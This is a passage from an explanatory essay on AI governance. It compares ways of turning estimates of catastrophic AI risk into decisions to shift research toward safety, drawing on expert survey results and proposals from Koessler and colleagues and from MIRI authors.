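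(C − prL) × t > 2K.

With the earlier numbers, a switching cost of 0.1 and a danger that returns after six months, the developer should end the shift only once the risk falls below 0.06%. If the danger would return after three months, the risk has to fall below 0.02%. Thermostats work the same way, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that it doesn't keep starting and stopping.

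Most of the gap should be below the threshold. Models keep getting more capable, so a rise in risk is more likely to last than a fall, and a developer that shifts toward safety a little early will probably soon need the extra safety research anyway.

### Acting on the estimate directly

There are at least four ways to connect the estimate to the decision, and they can give different answers for the same model. For example, suppose an assessor's middle estimate of the annual risk is 0.4%, her range is 0.05% to 3%, and the threshold is 1%.

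The simplest design compares her estimate with the 1% threshold. The estimate can take account of everything she knows, and the design still works if a danger comes from a capability that nobody thought to test. But the decision then depends only on a number that nobody can check and that the developer would like to be low. It also depends on whether she reports her middle estimate or her average. Her middle estimate is below 1%, and her average is about 0.85% if her uncertainty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A slightly wider range would raise the average above 1% without changing the middle estimate.

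The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* rated proposals from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They supported using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22) but were neutral on a strict rule against deploying a system above the threshold (0.00). They were strongly concerned that companies might downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. For example, an estimate above the threshold could require the company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the next step. Both groups were considering decisions such as whether to release a model, where a mistake would do more harm than a temporary change in the share of research devoted to safety. A less reliable estimate can therefore be enough to justify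 a shift, though it still has to fall on the right side of the threshold.

### Using it to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues prefer to use the risk estimate earlier, to set capability thresholds. A regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then uses a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without further safeguards. Developers then test for those capabilities.

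Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The annual risk is 0.2%. A model that made each group five times as likely to succeed would raise the risk to 1%. If 1% is the limit, the capability threshold is a fivefold improvement in a trial with novices. When a new model arrives, assessors run the trial and don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe again. If an assessor still estimates the annual risk at, say, 0.4%, that estimate matters only if it leads someone to revise the threshold.

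The best argument for this design is that people do the guesswork before they know which model or company it will affect. A trial result is also harder for a company to dispute than an opinion about world risk. The surveyed experts supported the idea only mildly (0.56). Asked whether capability thresholds should be *based* on risk thresholds, participants from companies were slightly against (−0.08) and the others were in favor (0.70).

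The main objection is that the threshold rests on unstated assumptions that go out of date. If easy access to AI tripled the number of groups that tried, the same fivefold improvement would mean a risk of 3%, but the trial's result would not change. The OECD's summary of its Paris workshop reports that several participants found it difficult to translate between risk and capability. The translation is harder still for loss of control, because there is no list of attackers to start from.

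A threshold for shifting research also has to come earlier than one for adding safeguards, because the research takes time. In the pathogen example, the regulator might order the shift at a twofold improvement, so that researchers could work on better safeguards before models reached a fivefold one.

### Acting on an upper bound

The third design compares the level with the top of the assessor's range, which is 3%, so the developer has to shift. The developer can avoid the shift by funding research that narrows the range, whereas a rule based on the middle estimate gives it no reason to find out more.

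Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. They cite the Dutch nuclear industry's limits, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times less likely. By that reasoning, AI catastrophe calls for a very large margin, because it would be among the largest and least reversible harms possible.

But this design can amount to a very low limit on the middle estimate. The top of her range is 7.5 times her middle estimate. If that ratio stays the same, a 1% limit on the upper bound is equivalent to a 0.13% limit on the middle estimate, which is close to the break-even level in the first example only by coincidence. If the range were as wide as those for some catastrophes, the upper bound would exceed any reasonable limit every quarter, and Lohn's Plausibility would be even higher.

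A regulator would also have to specify what "upper bound" means. If it means the value that the assessor thinks the risk has a 5% chance of exceeding, that 5% is even harder to check than her middle estimate. Her average already gives weight to the possibility of a 3% risk, so using the upper bound is more cautious than expected costs require. That may be reasonable for an irreversible harm, but the regulator should say openly how much extra caution it wants.

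### Making the developer show that the risk is low

The fourth design reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to shift toward safety research unless it shows that the risk is below the threshold. The assessor's range includes values above 1%, so the developer hasn't shown this and has to shift. A developer would gain nothing by keeping its test results secret, because missing evidence would count against it, whereas under the other designs missing evidence often helps the developer.

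The developer would present a safety case, and outsiders would check it. The experts in the survey supported requiring a safety case when a model passes a capability threshold (0.97). They agreed more strongly that accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds (1.28). Of all the survey's statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56).

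The objection is that nobody may be able to meet the standard honestly. In the earlier example, the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk is 5% if it is, so the total risk can't fall below 0.5%. That could meet a 1% threshold but never a 0.1% threshold. With a 0.1% threshold, the shift would therefore be permanent, and assessors' estimates would no longer affect it. This would be a grave defect if the rule stopped research entirely, but since it only shifts research toward safety, the result is a higher minimum share for safety work. That may be worth having, but it doesn't need a trigger.

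Companies might also respond with impressive but worthless calculations. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* opposes "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments" and values abundant caution over perfectly calibrated estimates. A regulator could make such calculations less tempting by setting a risk threshold that developers can realistically show they meet, such as 1%, and by rejecting any safety case that leaves out the chance that the case itself is wrong.

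### MIRI's demand for published numbers

Outsiders can't judge any of these designs without the developer's own figures. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, call on companies to publish them. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, though it presents their own views and doesn't speak for everyone there. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that were public in early 2025, and found that none had a process for putting probabilities on its risks. They want each company to publish at least:

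- the total risk it expects to cause
- how reliable its safeguards are
- how often its tests miss dangers or raise false alarms, and what balance between the two it accepts
- how much remaining risk it is willing to accept
- how it arrived at each number

A company that justifies its work by its benefits should estimate the benefits too. Its estimate of total risk has to include an allowance for dangers that nobody has identified. Anthropic's framework at the time left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger calls for a wide estimate, and that the company could leave the danger out only by arguing that the risk was below some stated figure.

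Critics would dispute whatever numbers the companies gave. Collman and colleagues answer this objection by saying that such disputes are largely the point, since people can't correct an estimate they never see. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. NASA's history also supports them in a way they don't mention. Because the shuttle's managers had given a number, Feynman could show how far it was from the engineers' estimate, which he could not have done if the managers had called the risk "very low" and the engineers had called it "low".

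Collman and colleagues expect honest numbers to show that the companies should stop, not merely move some researchers. They suspect that this is why the companies avoid publishing them. A developer that disagrees could use the same list to defend a shift, but it would need to add its estimate of the risk after the extra research. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate r, and a regulator can't tell from a published risk of 0.5% whether moving 30,000 chips is worthwhile.
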